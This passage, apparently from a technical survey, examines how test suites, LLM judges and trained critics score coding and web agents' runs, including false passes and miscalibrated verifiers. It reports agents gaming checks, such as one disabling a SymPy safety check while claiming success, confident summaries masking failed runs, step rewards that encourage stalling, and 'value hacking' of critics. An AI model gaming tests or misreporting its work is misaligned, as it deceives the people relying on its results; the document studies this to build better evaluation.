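The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

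The maintainers' rejection rate of half is much higher than 11%, but it is not a false-pass rate. They rejected some patches only for being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also got no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. However, the maintainers rejected other passing patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code. A verifier trained on test results would learn to accept all of these faulty patches.

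An agent may also reach a correct patch haphazardly. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1,136 passing OpenHands runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged other passing runs into a map of routes that had worked. They then scored each run on how well it matched the map and whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to editing it to checking the result. They called 122 runs (10.7%) "lucky passes", in which the agent had, for example, repeated a failed attempt without changing anything, undone its own progress, or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

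This is not a false-pass rate either, because the score doesn't directly measure whether the patch works. The cut-off for "lucky" was originally the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, so a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that looks like a failing one. If a verifier that reads the whole run marks a lucky pass down for the agent's poor method, it will disagree with the tests, and sometimes the tests will be right.

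### Correct patches that the tests reject

Tests also reject correct solutions, and the best-known audits of coding benchmarks are mainly about this error. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its article announcing the decision, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

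In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one test for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called get_annotation. The issue does not name this function, so a patch that solves the problem but uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees the description of only one.

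OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The audit is also a poor guide to false passes, because a model would almost always pass a task whose tests accept almost any patch, and OpenAI would not have chosen that task.

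METR found far fewer correct patches among those that failed the tests. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 failing patches on 27 issues and would have accepted a patch on only one issue. Both results can be right, because the reasons for failure change as agents improve. Weaker agents fail mostly because their patches are wrong. Stronger agents solve the tasks with fair tests but still fail those whose tests reject correct patches, so correct patches make up a larger share of their failures. A verifier's training data will therefore include more correct patches labeled "failure" when the failures come from a strong agent than when they come from a weak one.

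OpenAI's second audit covered SWE-bench Pro, and this one includes false passes. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) to be broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. The other 445 tasks didn't get the same close review, so the real share may be higher.

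Most of these flaws make correct patches fail. The one that causes false passes is low test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix through. The agents gave this as the main problem for 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers for 9.4% (about 69). Even on the Verified tasks where Yu and colleagues found weak tests, only 16% of the passing patches were wrong. The share of false passes on SWE-bench Pro could therefore be well below 9.4%, unless the filter missed weak tests in its other tasks.

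### Checks on web and desktop tasks

Text matching can pass wrong answers and fail right ones. WebArena's check for the phrase "a car in NYC" would pass a post that said "I am selling a car in NYC" and fail one that asked "Do I need a car in New York City?" State checks miss errors their writer did not foresee, such as an extra purchase. On the deliberately impossible tasks, an agent passes whether it gives up at once or searches the whole site first.

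One way to look for such errors on a large scale is to have strong judges grade the same runs and study where they disagree with the checks. Sun and colleagues found that the best judges agreed with the checks on close to 90% of the phone runs in AndroidWorld and came within about six points of that on WebArena. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the runs. A false pass would show up as a run that the check passed and the judge rejected. Only 12% of the OSWorld disagreements were of this kind, or about 3% of all runs. But the judges also tend to accept failed runs, so they probably missed many of the false passes. The other 88% of the disagreements came from a mixture of lenient judges and checks that were too strict.

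Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found much larger gaps on three web benchmarks. Their Universal Verifier is a prompted judge that writes a list of criteria for each task, picks out the screenshots relevant to each criterion and grades the run against the criteria. They used it to rescore runs by Fara-7B, a small model trained to operate a browser, and by a GPT-5 agent.

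| Benchmark | Agent | Success by the benchmark's own check | Success by the Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

The checks that come with WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are prompted judges too, so these gaps compare an elaborate judge with simpler ones and don't measure how often rules fail. The Universal Verifier is also strict. On two sets of human-labeled runs (140 and 106), it accepted only 1% and 8% of the failed runs but rejected about a third of the successful ones.

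Its success rates are therefore likely to be too low in some cases, and the human labels allow a rough correction. The 140 runs came from WebTailBench and Fara-7B, and on them the verifier accepted 68% of the successes and 1% of the failures. If s is the true success rate, the verifier should report

0.68 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s)

Setting this equal to the reported 23.2% gives a true rate of about 33%, so the benchmark's own figure of 39.6% would be six or seven points too high instead of sixteen. This assumes that the error rates from 140 runs hold for all 599, which they may not.

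Human labels are not a fixed standard either. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web runs with expert labels, annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had marked as successes and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. In a separate experiment, they showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning after the annotators had given a verdict. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had presumably overlooked a mistake that the verifier pointed out, and others may have deferred to a detailed argument.

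### A perfect verifier that scores 96%

False passes distort measurements of verifiers as well as agents. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and the tests pass 500 of them, but 40 of those are wrong. Suppose the 500 runs that fail the tests are all wrong. Then 460 runs are correct and 540 are wrong.

A verifier that judges every run correctly accepts the 460 and rejects the 540. It disagrees with the tests on the 40 false passes, so its accuracy on paper is 96%. A verifier that always repeats the test result gets 100%, although it is wrong about 40 runs. A worse verifier can beat the perfect one too:

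| Verifier | Accuracy against the tests | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every run correctly | 96% | 100% |
| Repeats the test result | 100% | 96% |
| Repeats the test result, but also rejects 20 correct runs | 98% | 94% |

The perfect verifier's AUC also falls below 1. If it gives 1 to every correct run and 0 to every wrong one, 40 of the 500 runs that passed get the same score as the failures, and its AUC is 0.96. If 11% of passes were false, as Wang and colleagues estimate, that would be 55 of the 500, and the verifier's accuracy would drop to 94.5%. Correct runs that the tests reject lower accuracy further. With 40 false passes and 25 correct runs among the 500 failures, accuracy would be 93.5% instead of 96%.

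Most current coding verifiers are far from this ceiling. The best verifier that Shum and colleagues trained on a single task collection had an AUC of 0.814, so its own errors clearly matter more than those of the tests. But the differences between verifiers are often small. In the same comparison, the versions trained on SWE-rebench and SWE-smith were about three points apart. A verifier could gain that much by learning the quirks of the tests, such as rarely checking unrequested changes. Someone would have to examine the runs on which the verifier and the tests disagree to find out whether this has happened, and if the verifier is right about most of them, it is better than its score indicates.

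### What false passes do to training and selection

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that a false pass is the worse error, because it lets a broken agent through, while a false fail only leads to a retry. The same is true when people filter runs to train a policy model, since a false pass adds a bad example to the data and a false fail only leaves out a good one. When training a verifier, the two errors are closer to equally harmful, since each adds a mislabeled run to the data.

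Wrong labels do more damage when they follow a pattern. If 8% of the successes were mislabeled at random, a verifier with enough training data could learn to ignore most of the errors, but the real errors cluster. Django and SymPy accounted for 76 of the 92 wrong patches that Yu and colleagues caught in SWE-bench Verified with their new tests, and all 92 came from 26 tasks. When several runs on one task take the same shortcut, each is labeled a success, and a verifier may learn that switching off a check is an acceptable way to stop an error message. The problem may be worse in the large training collections than in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks experts had screened by hand.

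Selection gains are also uncertain, because researchers usually grade the selected patches with the benchmark's own tests. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks with a single attempt, and selection raises this to 56. If 8% of the passes are false in both cases, the number of tasks truly solved rises from 46 to about 51.5, so the reported gain of six is nearly right. If the verifier tends to select patches that look convincing but are wrong, and 14% of the selected passes are false, the true number is only 48, a gain of about two. If the verifier is good at rejecting false passes and their share falls to 4%, the true number is nearly 54, a gain of about eight. Running the project's full test suite on the selected patches would narrow this range, though Wang and colleagues estimate that it would miss about three in ten of the wrong ones.

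False passes also inflate oracle pass@k more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, but each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes the tests. With sixteen independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If one does, oracle pass@k counts the task as one that a verifier could have solved by selecting the right attempt. Correctly rejecting the wrong patch then doesn't improve the verifier's score, so the gap closed is understated.

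## How does a verifier turn a coding agent's run into a score?

A verifier uses only the record of a run to predict whether it succeeded, without running the hidden tests. Most coding verifiers that return a score do this by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about the run and measuring the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no". Pan and colleagues built their SWE-Gym verifier this way in December 2024. Later verifiers kept the question but were trained on more data and took longer runs and the final patch as input. A smaller group of models, usually called critics, estimates a value at every step instead.

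### The yes-or-no question

Pan and colleagues' prompt first describes the model as an expert judge and lists what to check: whether the agent completed the main task, covered the edge cases and stated requirements, left errors in the final solution, and confirmed that the solution works. The whole run follows as plain text, with every message, command and output in order. For the Sphinx issue, that would be the bug report, the searches and the code they returned, the edit, any test output and the agent's closing remarks. The prompt ends with the question of whether the agent resolved the request, which the model must answer with only YES or NO.

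The researchers added the correct answer to the end of each prompt, YES if the run had passed the tests and NO if it had failed them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, to predict that answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it only 10%.

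This penalty is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 runs apart, and 70 of them passed. If it gives YES the probability p for all of them, the average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, so overconfidence raises the penalty. Training therefore pushes the model towards calibrated scores, at least on runs that resemble the training set.

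To score a new run, Pan and colleagues leave the answer blank and read off the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, l_yes and l_no:

score = exp(l_yes) ÷ (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose the model gives YES a log-probability of −0.51 and NO −1.61. Their probabilities are then 0.60 and 0.20, and the other 0.20 is spread over tokens that are neither answer, such as a line break. The score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. If a second attempt at the same task gets −0.05 and −3.20, its score is 0.96. Both verdicts are YES, but the scores show that the model favours the second attempt. The model doesn't have to write anything, so scoring takes a single pass through the text of the run.

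Pan and colleagues trained the verifier on 1,318 successful runs and the same number of failures. About a third of the successes came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest came from the agent they had trained themselves. The verifier did better when they trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA, its picks from eight attempts solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 27.2% when they retrained every weight. They suspect that LoRA limits overfitting, which is plausible for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 2,636 examples.

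A verifier can learn to predict its training labels without learning to judge code. In the runs that Pan and colleagues sampled from GPT-4o and Claude, at least a quarter of the failures ended within nine messages, while about 95% of the successes had 19 or more. A verifier could reject many of these failures because they are short, without understanding the code. That would raise its AUC but would not help it choose between two attempts of normal length. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025), which presents a verifier that reads patches, guards against a similar shortcut. Its test set of 1,340 patches leaves out empty patches and those that change only comments or tests, because a model could spot them without judging whether the fix works.

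### More data, longer runs and the final patch

The verifier in *R2E-Gym* (2025) uses a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, and the same YES-or-NO template, but it also reads the final patch. This should make its job easier. A run records edits one at a time, and an agent may change the same lines several times before it submits, so a verifier without the patch has to work out the final code for itself. According to Shum and colleagues, the verifier that came with DeepSWE, a coding agent released in 2025, builds on this design and can read longer runs. Their own SWE-RM, from December 2025, goes much further:

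| Verifier | Training runs | Repositories | Input | Longest input, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,636 | 11 | run | 32,000 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 10 | run and patch | 32,000 |
| DeepSWE | not disclosed | 10 | run and patch | 76,000 |
| SWE-RM | about 100,000 | about 170 | run and patch | 256,000 |

SWE-RM starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so reading long runs takes less compute. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 agents and kept about 100,000, after removing incomplete runs and runs with faulty tool calls. They also dropped every task that no run had solved, reasoning that its tests were probably unfair or its description too vague. This removes many wrong labels but probably also some of the hardest tasks.

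It may sound odd that a verifier with too little training data can choose worse when it has more attempts to choose from, since extra attempts can only add correct patches. But it takes only one failed run with an undeserved top score to spoil the choice. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and the verifier scores 2% of its failed runs above every successful one. The choice is then right if at least one attempt succeeded and none of the failures got an undeserved top score:

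| Attempts | Chance of choosing a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |

Shum and colleagues explain the decline in the same way. More attempts raise the chance that one is unlike anything in the training data, and a poorly trained verifier may give such a run a very high score. More training data also made the scores more reliable. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training runs to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

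Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures in a training set of fixed size. They tested the resulting verifiers on 32 runs per SWE-bench Verified task by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. "Best-of-32" is the share of tasks solved by the runs the verifier picked.

| Successes to failures | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
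|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The 2:1 mix has the best AUC and calibration for both agents, but the ratio matters little for selection. On Max's runs, the 1:4 verifier is ahead, but only by 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500.

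The large differences in calibration probably arise because the share of successes in a verifier's training data differs from the agent's success rate. A verifier trained on one success for every eight failures learns that about 11% of runs succeed, and its scores start from that rate. Max succeeds on about 67% of its attempts, 56 points more, which is close to the measured calibration error of 0.541. The 2:1 mix, in which 67% of runs are successes, matches Max almost exactly. The difference in success rates can't be the only cause, because the 1:4 verifier is better calibrated than the 1:2 one on both agents.

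If this is the main cause, the scores can be corrected without any retraining. The odds of success are the score divided by one minus the score, and the correction is:

corrected odds = odds × (odds of success for the new agent ÷ odds of success in the training data)

For a 1:8 verifier judging Max's runs, the multiplier is 2 ÷ ⅛ = 16. A score of 0.2 means odds of 0.25, which the multiplier raises to 4, so the corrected score is 0.8. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so AUC and selection don't change. It requires knowing roughly how often the new agent succeeds, which nobody knows on a repository without tests.

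A poor class ratio may also have contributed to the failed reinforcement learning run mentioned earlier. Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 runs. The one that worked as a reward was trained on runs from several agents and task collections, with a class ratio of 2:1. The one that made training collapse was trained only on Claude's runs on SWE-rebench tasks, with a ratio of 1:4. Because the class ratio, agents and task collections all differed, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

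The biggest practical obstacle for the older verifiers was probably the length of the runs:

| Longest input, tokens | Runs that can be scored | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Judging by the success rates, these are Max's runs, and a single attempt by Max solves 67.0% of the tasks. A verifier limited to 32,000 tokens therefore does little better than picking at random, because it cannot read seven of every eight runs and so cannot select correct solutions that are too long. Pan and colleagues applied the same limit to their training data, which removed 48 of the 491 successful runs they had collected from GPT-4o and Claude.

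The gain in the last row is harder to explain. Going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens makes only about 80 more of the 16,000 runs (0.5%) readable, yet it adds 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Those 80 runs may include the only good attempts at several hard tasks, but chance could also explain much of the gain, since each figure comes from a single selection among the same 32 runs. The 256,000-token window uses about twice as much GPU memory as a 32,000-token one.

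Shum and colleagues also compared the finished SWE-RM with the older SWE-Gym verifier. On Flash's runs, SWE-RM's AUC was only slightly higher (0.783 against 0.776), but its calibration error was much lower (0.051 against 0.223). Selection improved far more than the AUC would suggest. SWE-RM's picks solved 62.0% of the tasks, while the SWE-Gym verifier's solved 51.2%, slightly less than a single attempt. Most of the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC may have come from recognising easy tasks, and the length limit presumably hurt it as well.

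### A value for every step

A critic can score every step of a run, which makes it possible to intervene before the run ends. The OpenHands critic that Wang presented in April 2025 starts from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the SWE-Gym verifier, but it replaces the YES-or-NO answer with a regression head, a small extra layer that outputs a number for each action. It learns from the discounted test results described earlier. Wang's team used the critic only to choose among five finished runs, which raised the success rate from 60.6% to 66.4%. They planned to use its scores during runs later.

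*Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents*, a 2024 post from the cloud computing company Nebius, describes a procedure called 1-step lookahead. At each step, the policy model proposes several actions. The critic scores them all before the agent carries any out, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Suppose an agent has just found a faulty function and its four proposals are to edit the function, open the test file, run all the tests, or submit. If the critic scores them 0.48, 0.41, 0.44 and 0.12, the agent makes the edit, and the procedure starts again with the new history. This takes fairly little extra compute, because most of the compute for running an agent goes to reading the long history, which the four proposals share.

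The score for an action estimates how well the run will end if the agent takes that action and then carries on as usual. The score therefore depends on the agent, since a strong agent can succeed from a point where a weak one would fail. The Nebius critic is trained on runs by many models, so its prompt includes the name of the model that produced the run.

In the 2024 version, a successful run earned 20 points at the end and a failed one earned none. GPT-4o also scored each step, giving 0 if the action was clearly poor and 1 otherwise. These step rewards let the critic learn from fewer runs, but they created a risk that an agent would delay submitting a finished solution to collect more of them. Submitting a correct patch immediately is worth 20 points, while taking one more harmless step first is worth 1 + γ × 20, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, delaying is worth 20.8, more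 than submitting immediately. Nebius used γ = 0.85, which lowers the value of delaying to 18.

In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) extended this work with 80,000 runs. They dropped the step rewards and trained only on the final result, and a γ close to 1 then worked best. The runs became longer, and on reading them the researchers found that the agent was less likely to skip steps whose benefit comes later, such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix.

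They also found a good compromise between the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets. The method, TD(λ), mixes the critic's current score for the next step with the target already computed for that step:

target for step t = γ × [(1 − λ) × current score for step t+1 + λ × target for step t+1]

The last step's target is the real result. With λ = 1 this gives the Monte Carlo target, and with λ = 0 the one-step temporal-difference target. Here are all three for the invented run from earlier, in which the agent fixes a bug and then undoes the fix, with γ = 0.99:

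| Step | Current score | Monte Carlo (λ = 1) | λ = 0.7 | One-step (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. reproduces the bug | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 2. finds the function | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 3. fixes it | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 4. runs its own test | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 5. reverts and submits | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.7, the failure lowers the targets for the steps just before it much more than the targets for the early steps. When the critic guided the agent, this setting gave the highest success rate, above both extremes of λ.

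With four proposals per step, lookahead raised the success rate of Nebius's own agent from 22.8% to 32.4% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Going beyond eight proposals brought no further gain, which Zainullina and colleagues attribute to the limits of the critic. Lookahead tends to pick actions that the critic overrates. If four actions are equally good and the critic scores them 0.42, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.61, the agent takes the last one. Over dozens of steps, such choices lead the agent towards situations that the critic misjudges. The researchers found that the average scores of failed runs rose under lookahead, an effect they call value hacking. They suggest retraining the critic on the runs that lookahead produces.

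### Why the search can only go forward

Lookahead judges an action before its result is known, so the critic can estimate whether running the tests is a sensible next move, but not what the tests will show. Better search methods would try several actions, look at the results and return to the most promising point. Programs that play chess or Go do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to the same position many times.

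That requires restoring an earlier state, which is difficult for a coding agent. The agent usually works in a Docker container, a kind of lightweight virtual computer, where it edits files, installs packages and starts programs. Zainullina and colleagues call such an environment non-serializable, meaning that one cannot reliably save its state at an arbitrary moment and load it again. Docker can save a running container, but it doesn't always preserve the memory that programs share. Background processes may also come back with new ID numbers and lose the connection to the programs that started them.

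The alternative is to start a fresh container and repeat all the agent's actions up to the chosen point. This is slow, because trying just one different action at every step of a 30-step run means repeating 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29 = 435 earlier actions, some of which might be long test suites or compilations. It is also unreliable, because a program that depends on the time, random numbers or an outside server may behave differently the second time. Forbidding background processes, blocking sources of randomness and checking whether a repeated run has drifted from the original would help, and Zainullina and colleagues list all three as future work. The same difficulty affects the labelling method that restarts an agent from each step to see how often it succeeds.

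Choosing among finished runs avoids all this, because each attempt starts in its own fresh container. The Nebius critic can also choose this way, by comparing the scores of each run's last action. No steps follow the last action, so its score is the estimated chance that the run succeeded.

### What the run adds to the patch

The human fix for a SWE-bench task changes about 33 lines on average, so a patch is much quicker to read than a run of 19,000 tokens or more. But the patch leaves out how the agent got there, which is the reason to read the run. *TraceView* (2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting runs, points out that you can't tell from a failing patch whether the agent found the bug, ignored feedback or kept making the same mistake.

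*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie et al., 2026) turns this kind of information into a score. A model first writes a rubric for the issue, which may cover the files and functions to change, the kind of edit needed, whether the agent works in a sensible order and how many steps it should take. Each criterion has a weight, and a finished run's score is the weighted sum of how well it meets them. A rubric for the Sphinx issue might give 0.4 for finding the right function, 0.3 for leaving the output unchanged when the setting is off, 0.2 for testing after the last edit and 0.1 for finishing within 40 steps. A run that found the function and finished within 40 steps, but ignored the setting and tested only half of its change, would score 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. Two runs that both fail, or both succeed, can therefore get different scores.

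Han and colleagues train the scoring model on pairs of runs, pushing the score of the better run above that of the other. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In the rest, a prompted judge, MiniMax 2.5, decided which of two plausible runs had the better process. MiniMax 2.5 also wrote the rubrics used as training examples, so the standard for good process comes largely from one general model, which introduces circularity. Because the scoring model learns only to rank runs, its scores needn't match the chance of success.

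During a run, Han and colleagues use the same model to score proposed next actions, much as in Nebius's lookahead, and carry out only the most promising ones. The model was trained on complete runs, but here it has to score incomplete ones. The formula for generating a rubric also takes the task's test suite as an input. If that means the hidden tests, the scoring model has information that a verifier wouldn't have on a new issue.

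It is less clear how much reading the run helps when the verifier only has to judge whether the patch works. Pan and colleagues built a second verifier for Moatless Tools, the scaffold with a fixed workflow, that reads only the issue, the relevant pieces of code and the patch. Using it to choose among eight attempts per task raised the success rate from 19.7% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite. Their verifier for whole OpenHands runs raised it from 20.6% to 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents and benchmarks differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but the Moatless result shows that a patch with some surrounding code is enough for useful selection. The experiments by Shum and colleagues don't settle the question either, because their verifiers always read the run and the patch together.

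A run also contains much more that can mislead a verifier than a patch alone does. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that verifiers that don't execute code sometimes respond to surface features such as style instead of correctness. In a patch these might be tidy names and comments, but a run also includes the agent's own account of its work, which often ends with a confident summary whether or not the agent succeeded.

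Some false claims are easy to catch in the run. If the agent writes that all tests pass but the last test output shows two failures, a verifier only has to compare the two. A claim that is true but doesn't show that the patch is right is harder to judge. For example, the CodeStory agent that switched off SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates could have run the example from the bug report, seen it work and honestly reported success. Someone reading only the patch would see a skipped safety check, which looks suspicious, while someone reading the run would also see an apparently successful test. Evidence in a run can also be out of date. If an agent passes the tests, then makes one more edit and submits, the passing output belongs to an earlier version of the code.

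A verifier trained on test results should learn to discount unsupported claims, provided that the failed runs in its training data contain many of them. If nearly all the confident summaries come from successful runs, the verifier will learn to treat such summaries as evidence of success. Pan and colleagues' prompt could make this worse because it includes an instruction to check whether the agent verified its solution, and a run can look well verified even when the agent tested the wrong thing.

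One way to measure the effect is to show a verifier the same run with some parts hidden. The procedure in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) converts a finished run into a sequence of events, replaces a chosen part with a placeholder, and later restores the original. It doesn't execute anything again, so any change in the verdict must come from what the verifier could see or from randomness in its output. For a coding run, the procedure could hide the agent's messages but keep the commands, their output and the patch. If a failed run's score then dropped sharply, the verifier had been relying on the agent's messages.

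## What do written reasoning, repository inspection and test execution add to a coding verifier?

A verifier that returns only a score has to judge the patch from the text it is given, which usually includes the agent's own account of its work. Researchers have tried to improve on this by training verifiers to write out their reasoning, letting them search the repository, and running model-written tests. Running tests has the clearest benefit. In *R2E-Gym*, adding tests to a learned score raised the share of tasks solved from 42.8% to 51.0%. Searching the repository added about 0.03 to the AUC in an experiment where the verifier was also given the human fix. The benefit of written reasoning is still unclear because the largest study of it didn't include a verifier without reasoning for comparison.

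### Written reasoning

In the first stage of training, Hu and Chong's SWE-Critix, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, learned to reproduce GPT-5.5's analyses of 10,390 agent runs. Each analysis summarises how the agent tackled the issue, lists its mistakes, and explains why the run succeeded or failed.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on the other 109,000 or so training runs. The model wrote several analyses of each run, and each analysis received +1 if its verdict matched the tests and −1 otherwise. Training then made analyses with correct verdicts more likely. Half of these runs were successes, so always answering YES would have averaged zero. One pass through the data took about 533 hours on 128 processors, compared with 15 hours for the first stage.

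Accuracy on the test set rose from 57% to 66% and then to 78%. The table splits these figures by source and sets them beside the rule of always answering YES:

| Source of the test runs | Runs | Always YES | Before training | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 68% | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 65% | 56% | 71% | 78% |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 66% | 56% | 66% | 82% |
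| All | 43,445 | 66% | 57% | 66% | 78% |

The rise in accuracy from 57% to 66% comes mostly from formatting. By Hu and Chong's counts, the untrained model gave no usable verdict on 14% of the runs, and these count as errors. Its usable verdicts were nearly always YES and were correct 66% of the time.

The first stage did teach the model to reject runs, but it rejected many good ones. The second stage mostly corrected that:

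| Source of the test runs | Successes accepted, first stage | Successes accepted, second stage | Failures caught, first stage | Failures caught, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 46% | 67% | 64% | 52% |
| SWE-rebench | 69% | 79% | 76% | 77% |
| SWE-smith | 71% | 92% | 56% | 61% |
| All | 67% | 85% | 62% | 64% |

The final model still accepts 36% of the failed runs. Of the runs it accepts, 82% succeeded, but that figure depends on the agent's success rate, which here is two in three. If the error rates stayed the same and the agent succeeded on 30% of its attempts, only about half of the accepted runs would be successes.

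On the R2E-Gym runs, the final model is less accurate than always answering YES, and its balanced accuracy is only 60%. Hu and Chong suggest that it was trained on too few such runs. The labels may also be a cause, because a model wrote R2E-Gym's issue descriptions and may have left out some of what the tests check.

None of this shows that writing an analysis helps. Hu and Chong didn't train the same model on the same runs to answer YES or NO directly, and they leave for later work whether reinforcement learning would have been enough without the teacher's analyses. They also haven't yet checked whether the analyses are sound. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a mistaken analysis receives +1 if it ends in the right answer.

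For a verifier that outputs only YES or NO, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which allows a rough comparison with verifiers that return a bare score. SWE-Critix has an AUC of about 0.75, and the bare-score verifiers that Shum and colleagues trained reached 0.73 to 0.81 in their experiments. The runs were different, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it shows no sign of a large advantage for written reasoning. A YES-or-NO verdict is also awkward for best-of-k selection. If SWE-Critix accepts nine of sixteen attempts, something else has to choose among the nine, for example repeated verdicts on each attempt, which would multiply the compute needed.

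### Searching the repository

A correct patch can look wrong because it differs from the fix that the verifier expects, and a wrong patch can look right if the verifier can't see the code that calls the changed function. In Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues let the verifier look these things up. It works in three steps, all carried out by the same 9-billion-parameter model:

1. The model reads the issue and the human fix, and writes two to four questions. They may ask where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break.
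2. For each question, a separate copy of the model (a sub-agent) searches the repository with commands that can read files but not change them. It returns an answer with the relevant files and line numbers.
3. The model reads the issue, the human fix, the agent's patch and the answers, and then predicts 1 for a correct patch or 0 for a wrong one. The score is the probability of 1 relative to 0.

Zeng and colleagues give an example from matplotlib, a Python plotting library, where an issue concerned the colour of a small label beside a chart's axis. The human fix stored the colour in a helper variable, while the agent's patch made the same choice within a single expression. The patch passed the tests, but DeepSWE's verifier scored it 0.035. Dockerless scored it 0.996 after its sub-agents found that the patch covered both the horizontal and vertical axes and handled inherited and explicitly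 chosen colours correctly.

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of questions on 500 runs from SWE-bench Verified, half of them successful. The AUC was 0.783 with no questions, 0.810 with four, 0.796 with six and 0.803 with eight. An AUC of about 0.8 on 500 runs has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the differences beyond four questions are probably noise. The gain from the first four is more credible, because the verifier judged the same runs each time, but it is small. Searching also takes time, and scoring a run took about three minutes on average when Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless during training.

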